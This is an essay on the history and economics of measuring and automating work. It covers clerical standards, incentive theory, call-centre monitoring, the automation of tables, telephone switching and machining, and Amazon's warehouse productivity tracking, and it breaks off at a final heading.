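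Output at the standard was 57 per cent higher, but the bonus was large compared with the typists' wages, which ranged from $7 to $15 a week. If they worked 42 hours a week, a typist on $15 earned about 36 cents an hour, so 100 square inches of typing cost 28 cents before the change and 23 cents after it. For a typist on $7, the cost was about 13 cents both before and after, so the firm would have saved only by needing fewer typewriters and desks for the same amount of work.

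Measuring a whole job was harder than measuring typing. In 1913 the business magazine *System* described a device that recorded on a paper disc when a typewriter was in use. The magazine printed the record of a highly regarded stenographer who worked from eight until noon. Her machine ran steadily for only about 80 minutes, a third of the morning, but she finished all her work by noon. She spent most of the remaining time opening and sorting mail and taking dictation.

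Some managers responded by reducing the job to little more than typing. One had an office boy put together the sheets of typing paper and carbon paper, which he thought had taken the typists up to a minute a letter. He had the supervisor bring them the cylinders of executives' recorded dictation, so they could no longer choose the easy ones. Then he fitted a counter to each typewriter. Firms that gathered typists into a central pool took the same approach further. Giving the simple tasks to lower-paid workers saved money in the way Babbage had described, but the change also made the typists' output easier to compare.

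Women did most of this work, and by 1930 they made up about 95 per cent of American stenographers and typists. Davies found that management writers assumed executives were men and typists were women. Managers had more trouble with the older male clerks. One shipping clerk had kept his customers' delivery instructions in his head for more than twenty years, and his employer had to work hard to persuade him to use a file. Bookkeepers at the same firm took three years to accept ledgers with removable pages.

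### Standards for clerks

Herbert Casson, a writer on efficiency whose publisher was in London, drew up a list of what a clerk should do in an hour. Jot101's *The 100% office (1930)* (2013) reprints it:

| Task | Standard for one hour | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|
| Typing from shorthand | 182 square inches | – |
| Typing form letters | 200 square inches | – |
| Addressing letters (three lines) | 180 | 20 |
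| Opening letters | 300 | 12 |
| Folding letters by hand | 850 | 4.2 |
| Putting circulars in envelopes | 1,200 | 3 |
| Stamping letters | 1,600 | 2.3 |
| Sealing letters | 2,400 | 1.5 |
| Addressing by machine, fed by hand | 3,600 | 1 |

Casson's standard for form letters matches Leffingwell's target. He considered anything below 14 words a minute too slow for a typist working all day, but expected a quick typist to reach 38 on short jobs. A manager who timed only a short job could easily set a standard that no one could keep up all day, as Taylor's engineers nearly did when they timed ten men loading pig iron for 14 minutes.

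Later standards were even more detailed. The US Department of Defense's *Standardization of Work Measurement* (1975) lists times for hundreds of small clerical movements, measured in units of 0.036 seconds. It allows 0.18 seconds for a keystroke, 1.5 seconds for turning a page of copy, and 2 seconds for filing a document in a folder. At five keystrokes a word, a typist keeping to the keystroke time would type 67 words a minute, before any time for changing paper, correcting mistakes or resting. The department required its offices to use these times as far as possible wherever they set labour standards.

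The Census Bureau's *Tabulating Equipment* (1966) gives standard times for processing punched cards. The bureau had used them since 1962 to plan budgets, rate individuals and groups, and decide who qualified for incentive awards. The methods worked in offices in the sense that employers could set standards for routine clerical tasks and kept using them for decades. These standards covered what people did with paper, cards and machines, but not how long someone should take to decide what a letter ought to say.

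### Offices the engineers left alone

Davies found that many firms hardly used scientific management in 1930. Most were small, but some large ones also preferred hiring more clerks to reorganising those they had. Employers often blamed poor results on incompetent individuals and didn't see the office as something to redesign. The sociologist David Lockwood argued that most English offices had still changed little by 1958, because only the largest could afford the machines that suited closely managed work.

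Davies replied that an American manager could set standards for one or two clerks, with or without machines. She is right that this was possible, but her evidence comes largely from articles by people promoting the methods, who had an incentive to describe their successes. Grace Coyle, speaking at an academic meeting in 1929, thought the number of offices under scientific management was "no doubt proportionately small", though she expected it to grow.

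In the 1930s, Du Pont's industrial engineers studied every aspect of production, but the company kept them out of its offices and laboratories even while it was trying hard to cut costs. Nelson gives two reasons. The company already had a strong personnel department with authority over training and labour relations, and its executives seem to have assumed that industrial engineering concerned only the details of manufacturing, especially the work of machine operators. Because Du Pont never tried the methods in its laboratories, we can't tell from this case whether they would have failed there.

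Managers also had a personal interest in leaving their own offices alone. Braverman pointed out that a private secretary was a mark of rank as well as a help, and that top executives hesitated to take this privilege away from the junior managers they relied on to control everyone else. By the early 1970s some companies had done so anyway. They sent all typing to a "word processing center" and had one secretary in a separate support centre look after four to eight managers. Letter writers could pick standard paragraphs by number. Braverman thought such an office would handle routine work well but deal badly with errors and special cases, because few clerks would still know enough to resolve them.

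### Paying for the part that can be counted

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalised a related difficulty in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Many jobs combine work that an employer can measure with work that he can't. If he ties pay to the measurable work, the worker has a reason to neglect the rest.

Suppose an insurance clerk divides her time between answering letters, which her employer can count, and checking files for mistakes, which he can't observe. In the simplest version of the model, her pay is:

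pay = fixed wage + b × hours on letters + c × hours on checking

If an hour of one task tires her as much as an hour of the other, she will spend her time on whichever pays more. The employer can't see the checking, so c has to be zero. If b is above zero, she will then spend all her time on the letters. If he needs some checking, he does best to set b at zero too and pay a fixed wage, as long as she is willing to do a reasonable day's work without a bonus.

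In this invented example, a clerk on a fixed wage spends five hours on letters and three on checking. With a bonus of 20 cents a letter, she spends all eight hours on letters and works a fifth faster.

| In an eight-hour day | Fixed wage | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Letters answered | 50 | 96 |
| Value of the letters, at $2 each | $100 | $192 |
| Value of checking, at $35 an hour | $105 | $0 |
| Cost of the bonus | $0 | $19 |
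| Value to the employer, before the fixed wage | $205 | $173 |

The employer's records would show productivity up by 92 per cent, even though he was 16 per cent worse off. He might not find out for months, until the unchecked mistakes began to cost him money.

An employer can avoid the problem by finding a way to measure the neglected part, as the foreman did with his prepared lots of steel balls. He can also give the countable tasks to one person and the rest to another, which Holmström and Milgrom recommend in some cases. The typing pool fits this advice, since typists could earn a bonus for typing without neglecting other work. The salaried private secretary fits it too, although the job probably survived more because of its prestige than because of the economics of incentives.

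The theory sometimes predicts more neglect than occurs. Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List tested it with temporary workers who stuffed envelopes, in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2015). Piece rates did not lead to the careless work that the standard model predicts. The researchers suggest that workers were unsure how closely the employer could check their work, and took the piece rate as a sign that he could check it well. That seems plausible for envelopes, which anyone can open and check, but less so for legal advice or research, where even an expert may need years to recognise poor work.

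### Drucker's question

The management writer Peter Drucker admired Taylor and credited him with much of the twentieth century's rise in manual productivity. But in *The Practice of Management* (1954) he objected to Taylor's separation of planning from doing. He argued that distinguishing the two helps in analysing a job, but is no reason to give them to different people.

Drucker took this further in *Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (1999). A labourer shovelling ore knows what his task is, so an engineer studying the job can start with how best to do it. An engineer, teacher or nurse often has several possible tasks and many distractions, so Drucker thought the first question in knowledge work was "What is the task?" He thought the workers themselves had to answer it, because they knew the work better than their managers did. He also thought they should take responsibility for their own productivity,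 and that the quality of their output should count at least as much as its quantity.

Drucker's example was a hospital that asked its nurses what their task was. Some said caring for patients and others said satisfying the doctors, but they all agreed that paperwork, arranging flowers, and answering telephone calls from relatives got in the way. The hospital gave these chores to a clerk on each floor. According to Drucker, the time nurses spent at the bedside more than doubled within four months, and very few nurses now quit.

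The remedy is the one that freed typists from assembling carbon paper, except that the nurses decided which jobs were chores, because they knew which interruptions mattered to patients. But Drucker's measure, time at the bedside, doesn't show whether patients recovered sooner, and one anecdote can't show how often the approach works. The nurses' disagreement is also a problem for his argument. If workers disagree about what their task is, somebody has to choose between their answers, and a hospital's managers and patients have a fair claim to be involved.

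Drucker accepted Taylor's methods for some skilled work. He thought a surgeon needed knowledge and judgement to make a diagnosis, but that the operation itself included repetitive manual work that hospitals could study and improve much as Taylor had. On this view, managers should ask which parts of a job have a settled purpose and a result they can check.

### Call centres

Call centres, which spread rapidly in the 1990s, are a hard test of these arguments. Their workers talk to customers and solve problems, but they often follow a script. The telephone system records the length of every call and break, and supervisors can listen in without warning. Office managers in the 1920s attempted similar monitoring by facing all the desks one way and placing the supervisor behind them.

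Sue Fernie and David Metcalf, in *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone* (1998), compared call centres to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know when a guard is watching. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain replied in *"An Assembly Line in the Head"* (1999) that the comparison exaggerated managers' control, because workers found ways around the monitoring and some joined unions.

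*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), by Lawrence Brown and colleagues, found a surprising number of calls shorter than ten seconds in the records of an Israeli bank's call centre. Agents had been hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The paper notes that this often happens when a company puts too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls. An agent who takes nine calls of 200 seconds and hangs up on a tenth after 5 seconds lowers her average call time by almost 10 per cent.

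More checking can reduce such cheating, but not everyone needs it. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied a company whose callers asked people for donations and earned more when they reported more pledges. The company telephoned some donors afterwards to confirm. In an experiment, it secretly reduced the number of false pledges it told callers about. Some callers then reported more false pledges, but many others did not.

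Close measurement can also give workers more freedom. Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency, let half of a group of call-centre volunteers, chosen at random, work from home four days a week for nine months. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015) that the home workers' performance rose by 13 per cent compared with those who stayed in the office. About nine points came from working more minutes in each shift, because they took fewer breaks and sick days, and four from handling more calls a minute. The quality of their calls did not fall, and they quit half as often. Ctrip could try this without a supervisor in the room because its computers still counted the calls and its staff still reviewed recordings.

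Rosemary Batt's research gives some support to Drucker's view that workers should have a say in how they do their jobs. In *Work Organization, Technology, and Performance in Customer Service and Sales* (1999), she found that employees in self-managed teams at an American telephone company sold 9.3 per cent more per person than those under traditional supervision, and rated their own service higher. The company did not assign people to teams at random, so better workers or offices may account for part of the difference.

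Staff turnover was one drawback of tightly controlled jobs for employers. *The Global Call Center Report* (2007), by David Holman, Batt and Ursula Holtgrewe, covered almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries and found that a typical centre lost about a fifth of its staff each year. In an earlier survey of 354 American centres, *Managing Customer Services* (2002), Batt found that fewer people quit, and sales grew faster, where employers combined skilled work and a say in decisions with better pay and job security. She studied these practices as a package, so an employer can't use her results to predict how many people would stay if he only relaxed the monitoring.

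How managers use the measurements may matter as much as how many they take. Holman, Claire Chissick and Peter Totterdell surveyed 347 agents at two British call centres in *The Effects of Performance Monitoring on Emotional Labor and Well-Being in Call Centers* (2002). Agents reported better well-being where the criteria were clear and managers used the results to help them improve, and worse where they felt the monitoring was intense. Unhappy agents may be quicker to describe the same monitoring as intense, so the survey can't show how much the monitoring itself reduced well-being.

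## Once a job had been broken down, did a machine take it over?

Babbage thought that dividing up work prepared it for machinery. He wrote that the division of labour reduces each process to the use of a simple tool, and that a machine is a set of such tools driven by one source of power. *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* quotes this passage with some approval. Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) that Babbage saw dividing work into standard, measurable tasks as a necessary step towards automating labour entirely.

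If that is how automation usually happens, machines should arrive after somebody has broken a job down, and fairly soon after. Four jobs give very different results:

| Job | Broken down | Done by machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating mathematical tables | 1791 | Mostly in the 1950s and 1960s | About 160 years |
| Connecting local telephone calls | By about 1910 | Invented in 1889, used by AT&T from 1919, completed in 1978 | The invention came first |
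| Cutting metal in small batches | 1880–1906 | From 1952 | About 50 years |
| Laying bricks | 1909 | Robots on sale from about 2015, but people still lay most bricks | More than a century |

### Tables made by addition

Gaspard de Prony's mathematical tables are the best case for Babbage's view, because Babbage designed a machine to do what de Prony's least skilled workers did. Some of these workers were unemployed hairdressers, according to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers*. They could produce logarithms by adding and subtracting because de Prony used the method of differences. Babbage later demonstrated the method with the formula x² + x + 41:

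| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | – | – |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2. To find the next value, a worker adds 2 to 8 to get 10, and then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. He never multiplies and doesn't need to know the formula. Logarithms have no difference that stays exactly constant, but over a short stretch of the table the fifth difference hardly changes. De Prony's skilled calculators therefore worked out a new starting point every 200 entries, and the others filled in the entries in between.

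In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage described a small engine that did such additions with wheels and calculated thirty values of his formula in two and a half minutes. He estimated that a full-sized engine would cut the staff needed for tables like de Prony's from 96 to 12. It would replace everyone who only added and subtracted, but a few skilled calculators would still have to prepare the numbers for it.

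Lovely sees the engine as part of an effort to discipline workers, and quotes Babbage's remark that machinery is a check on their "idleness" and "dishonesty". That remark comes from Babbage's later book about factories. *Automatic Computation* describes the usual view, that he built his engines to eliminate errors from tables. In the letter to Davy he gave both errors and labour as reasons. One friend had found more than five hundred mistakes in one set of French astronomical tables.

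Babbage never finished a full-sized engine, and other machines were slow to take over. Daston (2017) reports in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that a French businessman invented the first commercially successful calculating machine in 1820 but had sold only about 500 by 1865. A 1933 survey found that scientists still did most of their calculating in their heads, with pen, paper and printed tables.

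Daston's account of the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors, shows how much work a machine could create. In 1928 its superintendent wanted to lease a punched-card machine to calculate the Moon's positions. The old methods cost £500 a year, while the machine would cost £607, including £234 in wages for the women who would punch twelve million figures onto cards and run them through it. He had to justify the expense by promising greater speed and accuracy later.

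The office also had to break the work down again. One man with a master's degree used to calculate the Moon's transits alone and hand in the results four or five months later. Once the office had machines, its next superintendent, Leslie Comrie, divided the job among six or seven people and gave them 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines took up 20 to 30 per cent of the calculation, but he estimated the new methods were still at least 20 per cent cheaper.

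Georges Bolle, who introduced similar machines at a French railway, summed up his advice as "First organize, then mechanize". Comrie's experience supports this advice, but it also shows that an employer may break a job down because he already has a machine in mind. Steps that suited people did not necessarily suit a machine. Daston notes that calculating machines rarely worked the way people had learned to calculate, and that different machines used different procedures.

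Large rooms of human "computers" survived into the 1940s. The US government set up the Mathematical Tables Project in 1938 as work relief. The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* describes how the project divided long calculations among hundreds of people, very few of whom had studied mathematics. In 1940 it employed more than 300 computers, half of whom used only paper and pencil, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The US Army chose six of its women computers to program ENIAC, an early electronic computer that did the ballistics calculations they had been doing by hand. IBM began selling its 701 electronic computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all the work of human computers.

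De Prony's division of labour gave Babbage a clear description of what a machine would have to do. But machines took about 160 years to take over the work, mostly because the hardware was not yet fast, cheap and reliable enough, and dividing the work further could not have changed that.

### The operator and the dial

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Solidarities' *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* describes how, in the early years, they worked at a fairly relaxed pace and often chatted with customers. Managers then applied scientific management, reducing the job to simple motions, watching operators closely, and limiting their conversation to set phrases from a manual. British exchanges introduced standard phrases in 1908.

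Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that in a large American telephone exchange, the operator who took callers' requests might handle 200 to 300 an hour at busy times, or one every 12 to 18 seconds. Another operator, who completed the connections, might make 800 to 1,000 an hour, or about one every four seconds.

The automatic exchange that replaced telephone operators was older than most of this routine. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented it in 1889, and an exchange in La Porte, Indiana, began using an automatic system in 1892. In the later version with a dial, each turn sent electrical pulses that moved a series of switches at the exchange until the right line was connected. The machine did not imitate an operator's movements, and callers took over part of her job by entering the number themselves.

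AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, experimented with automatic switching in the early 1900s but did not recommend it to its local companies until 1917. The first installation followed in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. About 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. Dialling replaced the last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, California, 89 years after Strowger's invention.

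AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching partly because manual switching worked so well. According to an internal history that Feigenbaum and Gross quote, manual switching had become fast, accurate and dependable in exchanges of almost every size, while the early automatic equipment saved little money. By making its operators more efficient, AT&T had left itself less to gain from replacing them with machines. This effect counts against the claim that breaking down a job leads to its automation.

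Operators were also involved in nearly everything else the company did. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, and helped callers who were lost. To do without them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, buildings and accounts. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

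Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. Suppose that billing a call involves two tasks, switching and record-keeping, and costs $1 before any savings. Automating either task saves 15 cents. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves another 20 cents because they fit together. (The figures are invented.)

| | Cost |
|---|---|
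| Both manual | $1.00 − $0.20 = $0.80 |
| Only switching automated | $1.00 − $0.15 = $0.85 |
| Both automated | $1.00 − $0.30 − $0.20 = $0.50 |

Automating only the switching makes the company worse off, but automating both would cut the cost by more than a third. The company therefore has to pay for all the changes together, which is worthwhile only if it has enough customers.

Large telephone exchanges had the most to gain from dialling, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. 45,000 subscribers can form just over a billion pairs. AT&T also worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire as operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population explained far more about whether it switched to dialling by 1940 than any other characteristic they examined.

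Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. Operators in the two towns presumably did much the same scripted work, so how far AT&T had broken down the job can't explain the 14-year gap.

### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to the women. Women usually changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees compiled by genealogists to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared operators in cities that switched to dialling with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

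Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable operators in other cities to be working as telephone operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working tended to be in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less.

A census taken every ten years doesn't record what happened in between. A government survey of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs found that 51 were working a year later, 18 of them for the telephone company. Many had been unemployed for a while and were now earning less.

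Young women who entered the labour market after the switch to dialling did better. The switch reduced the number of operators aged 16 to 25 by 50 to 80 per cent and eliminated nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T recruited. Yet the proportion of this group in work did not measurably change. More became typists and secretaries, and more, especially the youngest, worked in restaurants, where pay was lower.

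Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for the women the telephone companies no longer needed. They found a weaker recovery in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

The estimated effect on employment is close to zero but not very precise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The estimates also don't rule out a change in wages of up to 10 per cent in either direction. The evidence that women who were already operators were harmed is stronger than the evidence that later entrants were not.

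### Bricklaying after Gilbreth

Frank Gilbreth published his *Bricklaying System* in 1909. Few manual jobs have been described in such detail, but people still lay most bricks by hand.

Construction Robotics, an American company, brought out a bricklaying robot called SAM in about 2015. Its arm puts mortar on a brick and places it on the wall, while masons work alongside to finish the joints and build the difficult parts. The Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR, is a truck with a long boom that lays large blocks. It uses adhesive instead of mortar, which is one of the hardest materials for a robot to handle. Neither machine follows the sequence of movements that Gilbreth taught.

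Gilbreth's instructions were of limited use to a robot's designer because they relied on abilities that every bricklayer already had. He could tell a man to press a brick into place because the man could feel the mortar give and see when the brick was level. A robot must measure these things, on a building site where the ground is uneven, the wind moves the arm and no two bricks are quite the same.

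Gilbreth's improvements also reduced the amount a builder could save by using a machine. Suppose a bricklayer earned 60 cents an hour. At the old pace of 120 bricks an hour, his labour cost half a cent a brick. At the 350 that Gilbreth reported, it cost about 0.17 cents. A machine that replaced the bricklayer entirely would then save the builder only about a third as much per brick as it would have before Gilbreth's changes.

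### Recording the machinist

Metalworkers had automatic lathes before Taylor began his experiments. From the 1870s, lathes guided by specially shaped discs, or cams, made huge numbers of screws. But a new part needed new cams, which cost too much for a small batch, so machinists continued to make most small batches themselves.

After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate this work. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine could then repeat them. General Electric and other companies built such systems in the late 1940s. With numerical control, a programmer worked from the drawing, calculated the tool's path, and coded it as numbers on a tape. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, with funding from the US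 Air Force.

Like Taylor's instruction card, a numerical-control program specified the cuts, speeds and feeds for a job. The programmer also specified the exact path of the tool, and wrote everything in a form the machine could follow. Record-playback needed no such breakdown, because the machine recorded a machinist's movements as he made a part and then repeated them. If both methods worked, engineers had no technical need to analyse a job before automating it.

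David Noble, who applied Braverman's ideas to machine tools, argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers chose numerical control largely because it took control away from machinists. He found engineers and managers who said so, explaining that with record-playback the machinist still set the speeds, feeds and pace, whereas numerical control gave these decisions to management. Noble also showed that the market had not simply picked the cheaper method. By his count, the military spent at least $62 million developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the Air Force paid to install more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories.

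Noble added that the new machines still depended on skilled operators, who corrected faulty programs and stopped the tool before it ruined a part. In the late 1960s, General Electric began an experiment at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that gave operators of such machines more responsibility. Noble thought managers eventually ended the experiment because it threatened their authority.

His critics reply that record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist could do by hand. Aircraft makers wanted wing panels and other parts with complicated curves. Designers defined these curves mathematically, and no machinist could have cut them accurately enough for the first recording. John Parsons, who proposed the project to the Air Force, had started by trying to calculate the shape of helicopter rotor blades. A programmer could also change one dimension without asking a machinist to make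 the whole part again.

The objection seems decisive for these aircraft parts, but it is weaker for the ordinary parts most machine shops made. Record-playback might have done well there if anyone had invested as much in it. Noble's evidence establishes that control was one motive, but not how many firms would have chosen differently without it. Managers also did not keep the control they had hoped for. In the 1970s, manufacturers began to build small computers into machine tools, and machinists in many shops learned to write or edit the programs themselves.

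### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a general theory of which tasks computers take over in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. This is different from whether people find it repetitive or easy. Their examples included:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
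|---|---|---|
| Mental | Bookkeeping, calculation | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people |
| Manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting | Cleaning a building, driving a lorry |

The theory predicts that as computers get cheaper, employers use them to replace people in routine tasks. Employers also want more people for non-routine mental tasks, because cheap calculation and record-keeping make a good analyst or manager more productive. Computers have much less effect on non-routine manual tasks.

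The three economists tested this with official ratings of what American jobs required between 1960 and 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster, even among workers with the same education. The economists estimated that the theory could account for about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates from 1970 to 1998. But the ratings were rather crude. The economists used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, although a surgeon also needs dexterity in situations that no rule fully covers.

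Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, limited what employers could automate. The philosopher Michael Polanyi put the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards that side, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn he needs is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to stay upright.

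An engineer could break a job down completely for a worker and still leave most of the problem unsolved for a machine. An instruction card only has to tell a machinist to clamp a casting, but a machine builder has to specify where the casting is, how hard to grip it, and what to do if it slips. Connecting a local call was much easier to automate because the number determined the connection. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies required more judgement, and AT&T kept operators for them after it had installed dials.

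A machine builder could also find the routine tasks in a job before an engineer had divided it among workers. In the comparison of hand shops with factories in the 1890s, Atack and colleagues found that, most often, one hand task became one factory task with the same content, often with steam power. Many of the hand tasks belonged to craftsmen who each did a whole series of them. Atack and colleagues also cite evidence that steam power itself increased the division of labour, in which case the machine came before the job was broken down.

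Engineers have often avoided the need for tacit knowledge by changing the job, as AT&T did when it asked callers to dial and FBR did when it replaced mortar with adhesive. They can also record a skilled person's movements. Machine shops adopted numerical control instead of this method, known as record-playback, but from the late 1960s manufacturers used a similar one to teach robots to spray paint. The rule that a programmer must be able to write down the steps is now much weaker, because AI systems that learn from examples can do some tasks, including driving, that Autor and his co-authors classed as non-routine.

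### When automation increases employment

A machine that takes over part of a job may not reduce the number of people who do it, because it can make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods sell in larger quantities. The economist James Bessen studied this effect in *Automation and Jobs* (2019). Whether the number of workers falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price.

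Suppose output per worker doubles and the price halves. If demand has a constant elasticity, buyers now want 2^e times as much. Each worker produces twice as much, so the number of workers changes by:

2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

Bessen found that employment in the American cotton, steel and car industries grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, and then fell while productivity kept rising. He attributes this to a change in the elasticity of demand. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and they bought much more cloth when the price fell. Over the century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Once people had plenty of clothes,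 further price cuts did little to increase sales, so each gain in productivity reduced the number of jobs.

The formula assumes that the price falls as much as labour productivity rises, which is often too optimistic. If wages are half the cost of a product and other costs stay the same, doubling output per worker cuts the price by a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, buyers then want 1.78 times as much (1 ÷ 0.75²), and employment falls by 11 per cent. Employment would rise only if the elasticity were above 2.4.

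Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to the machine. The telephone industry had nearly 190,000 operators in 1930. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, the number at AT&T alone peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, when well over half of its telephones already had dials. More people had telephones and made the kinds of calls that still needed an operator. That growth did little for women who had lost their jobs when their exchange switched to dial.

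Higher demand protects jobs only while people still do part of the work. Bessen found that of about 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census, only one, lift operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. In most of the others, machines took over only some of the tasks. Demand for calculation grew enormously when electronic computers made it cheap, but this did not protect the human computers' jobs because machines did all the additional arithmetic.

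## Is manual work today being engineered and automated in the same way?

At Bethlehem, Taylor's clerks moved labourers around a two-mile yard with maps, messengers and slips of paper. Online retailers now direct warehouse workers through scanners and screens that also time them. Amazon, the second-largest private employer in the United States, is the best-documented case.

Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's methods comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee. Senator Bernie Sanders, a persistent critic of Amazon, led the investigation. The committee's majority staff conducted 135 interviews, mostly with workers, and obtained 285 documents from the company. The workers volunteered, so we can't tell from their accounts how common each practice is. The documents are better evidence of how the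 system works.

### From a scan to a written warning

A worker logs in at a workstation and scans each item she handles. The software uses the scans to calculate her "rate" (items per hour) and her "takt time" (the average number of seconds between scans). It also adds up her idle time.

Managers compare these figures with targets, which vary with the building, the job and the season. The targets seem to come largely from Amazon's central systems. In warehouses with robots, workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods on shelves and up to 450 for taking them off. People who load small packages into a sealing machine reported an expected rate of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which adds up to 5,400 in a shift with nine working hours.

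Some targets apply to each step of a task, as Taylor's element times did. A packer near St Louis had a card that gave her a time for each step, from taping the box to putting it on the conveyor. She had 37 seconds for the whole job. For another job, supervisors record on a checklist whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items.

The packer's hourly target was 80 boxes, or 45 seconds each, which is 22 per cent longer than 37 seconds. The difference may be an allowance for rest and delay, or time when she had no orders to pack. Other workers had less leeway. One man had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including any time he spent stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine.

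Idle time alone can lead to discipline. In December 2023, a worker in DuPont, Washington, had 48 minutes of idle time, which he attributed to several trips to the toilet. His manager excused 14 minutes, including the walk through the million-square-foot building, and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Further warnings can end in dismissal.

Amazon deals with slow work separately. Each week it compares people who do the same job in the same building, and it may discipline the slowest 5 per cent. It exempts anyone with less than 160 hours' experience. In 2020 it flagged the slowest workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

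Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way, and it denies having "fixed quotas". The denial is accurate only in the sense that the targets change, and workers can still lose their jobs for working too slowly.

### A ranking instead of a daily task

| | Taylor's daily task | Amazon's warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The planning office | Central systems and local managers |
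| Whose work it comes from | First-class men, timed by an observer | For discipline, everyone doing that job in the building that week |
| Rest | An allowance in the standard time | Scheduled breaks, but other pauses can count as idle time |
| Reward for speed | 30 to 100 per cent more pay | No regular bonus, occasional small prizes |
| Feedback | A slip of paper the next morning | Often a screen that updates during the shift |

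Sanford Thompson spent six years timing eight building trades. Amazon's scanners time every worker all day at almost no extra cost, because the company needs the scans anyway to track its stock. Amazon can therefore judge each worker against everyone else instead of against a standard that an engineer worked out in advance.

In principle, everybody in a shop could finish Taylor's daily task, but a ranking always has a bottom 5 per cent. If twenty packers do the same job, one of them is at risk each week, even if they all speed up by 10 per cent. If the slowest packer leaves, the next slowest becomes the one at risk without having slowed down. A minimum like the one Amazon used in 2020 relieves much of this pressure, because nobody who works at more than half the expected rate is in danger.

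Ranking workers also makes soldiering harder to organise. The lathe hands at Midvale could protect themselves by agreeing on a pace. Packers could do the same, but any packer who secretly worked a little faster would be safer at the others' expense.

The missing bonus is the biggest departure from Taylor, who thought a daily task was useless without extra pay. Amazon's policy even forbids gifts that encourage people to work faster, though some warehouses have held contests with vending-machine coins or extra unpaid time off as prizes. Many workstations also have games in which a worker advances by working faster. According to Amazon's auditing software, people who play become 20 per cent more productive over time than people who don't. Keen workers may be more likely to play, so the games could have a much smaller effect.

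The economist Richard Edwards used the term "technical control" for machinery and work flows that managers design to get more effort out of workers. As Qin and Cheon explain, he distinguished it from the personal authority of a foreman and from control by company rules. Amazon combines all three. In its robotic warehouses, shelves often arrive at a workstation one right after another, supervisors have to speak to the slowest workers on every shift, and written policies determine who gets a warning.

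### Faster work and more minor injuries

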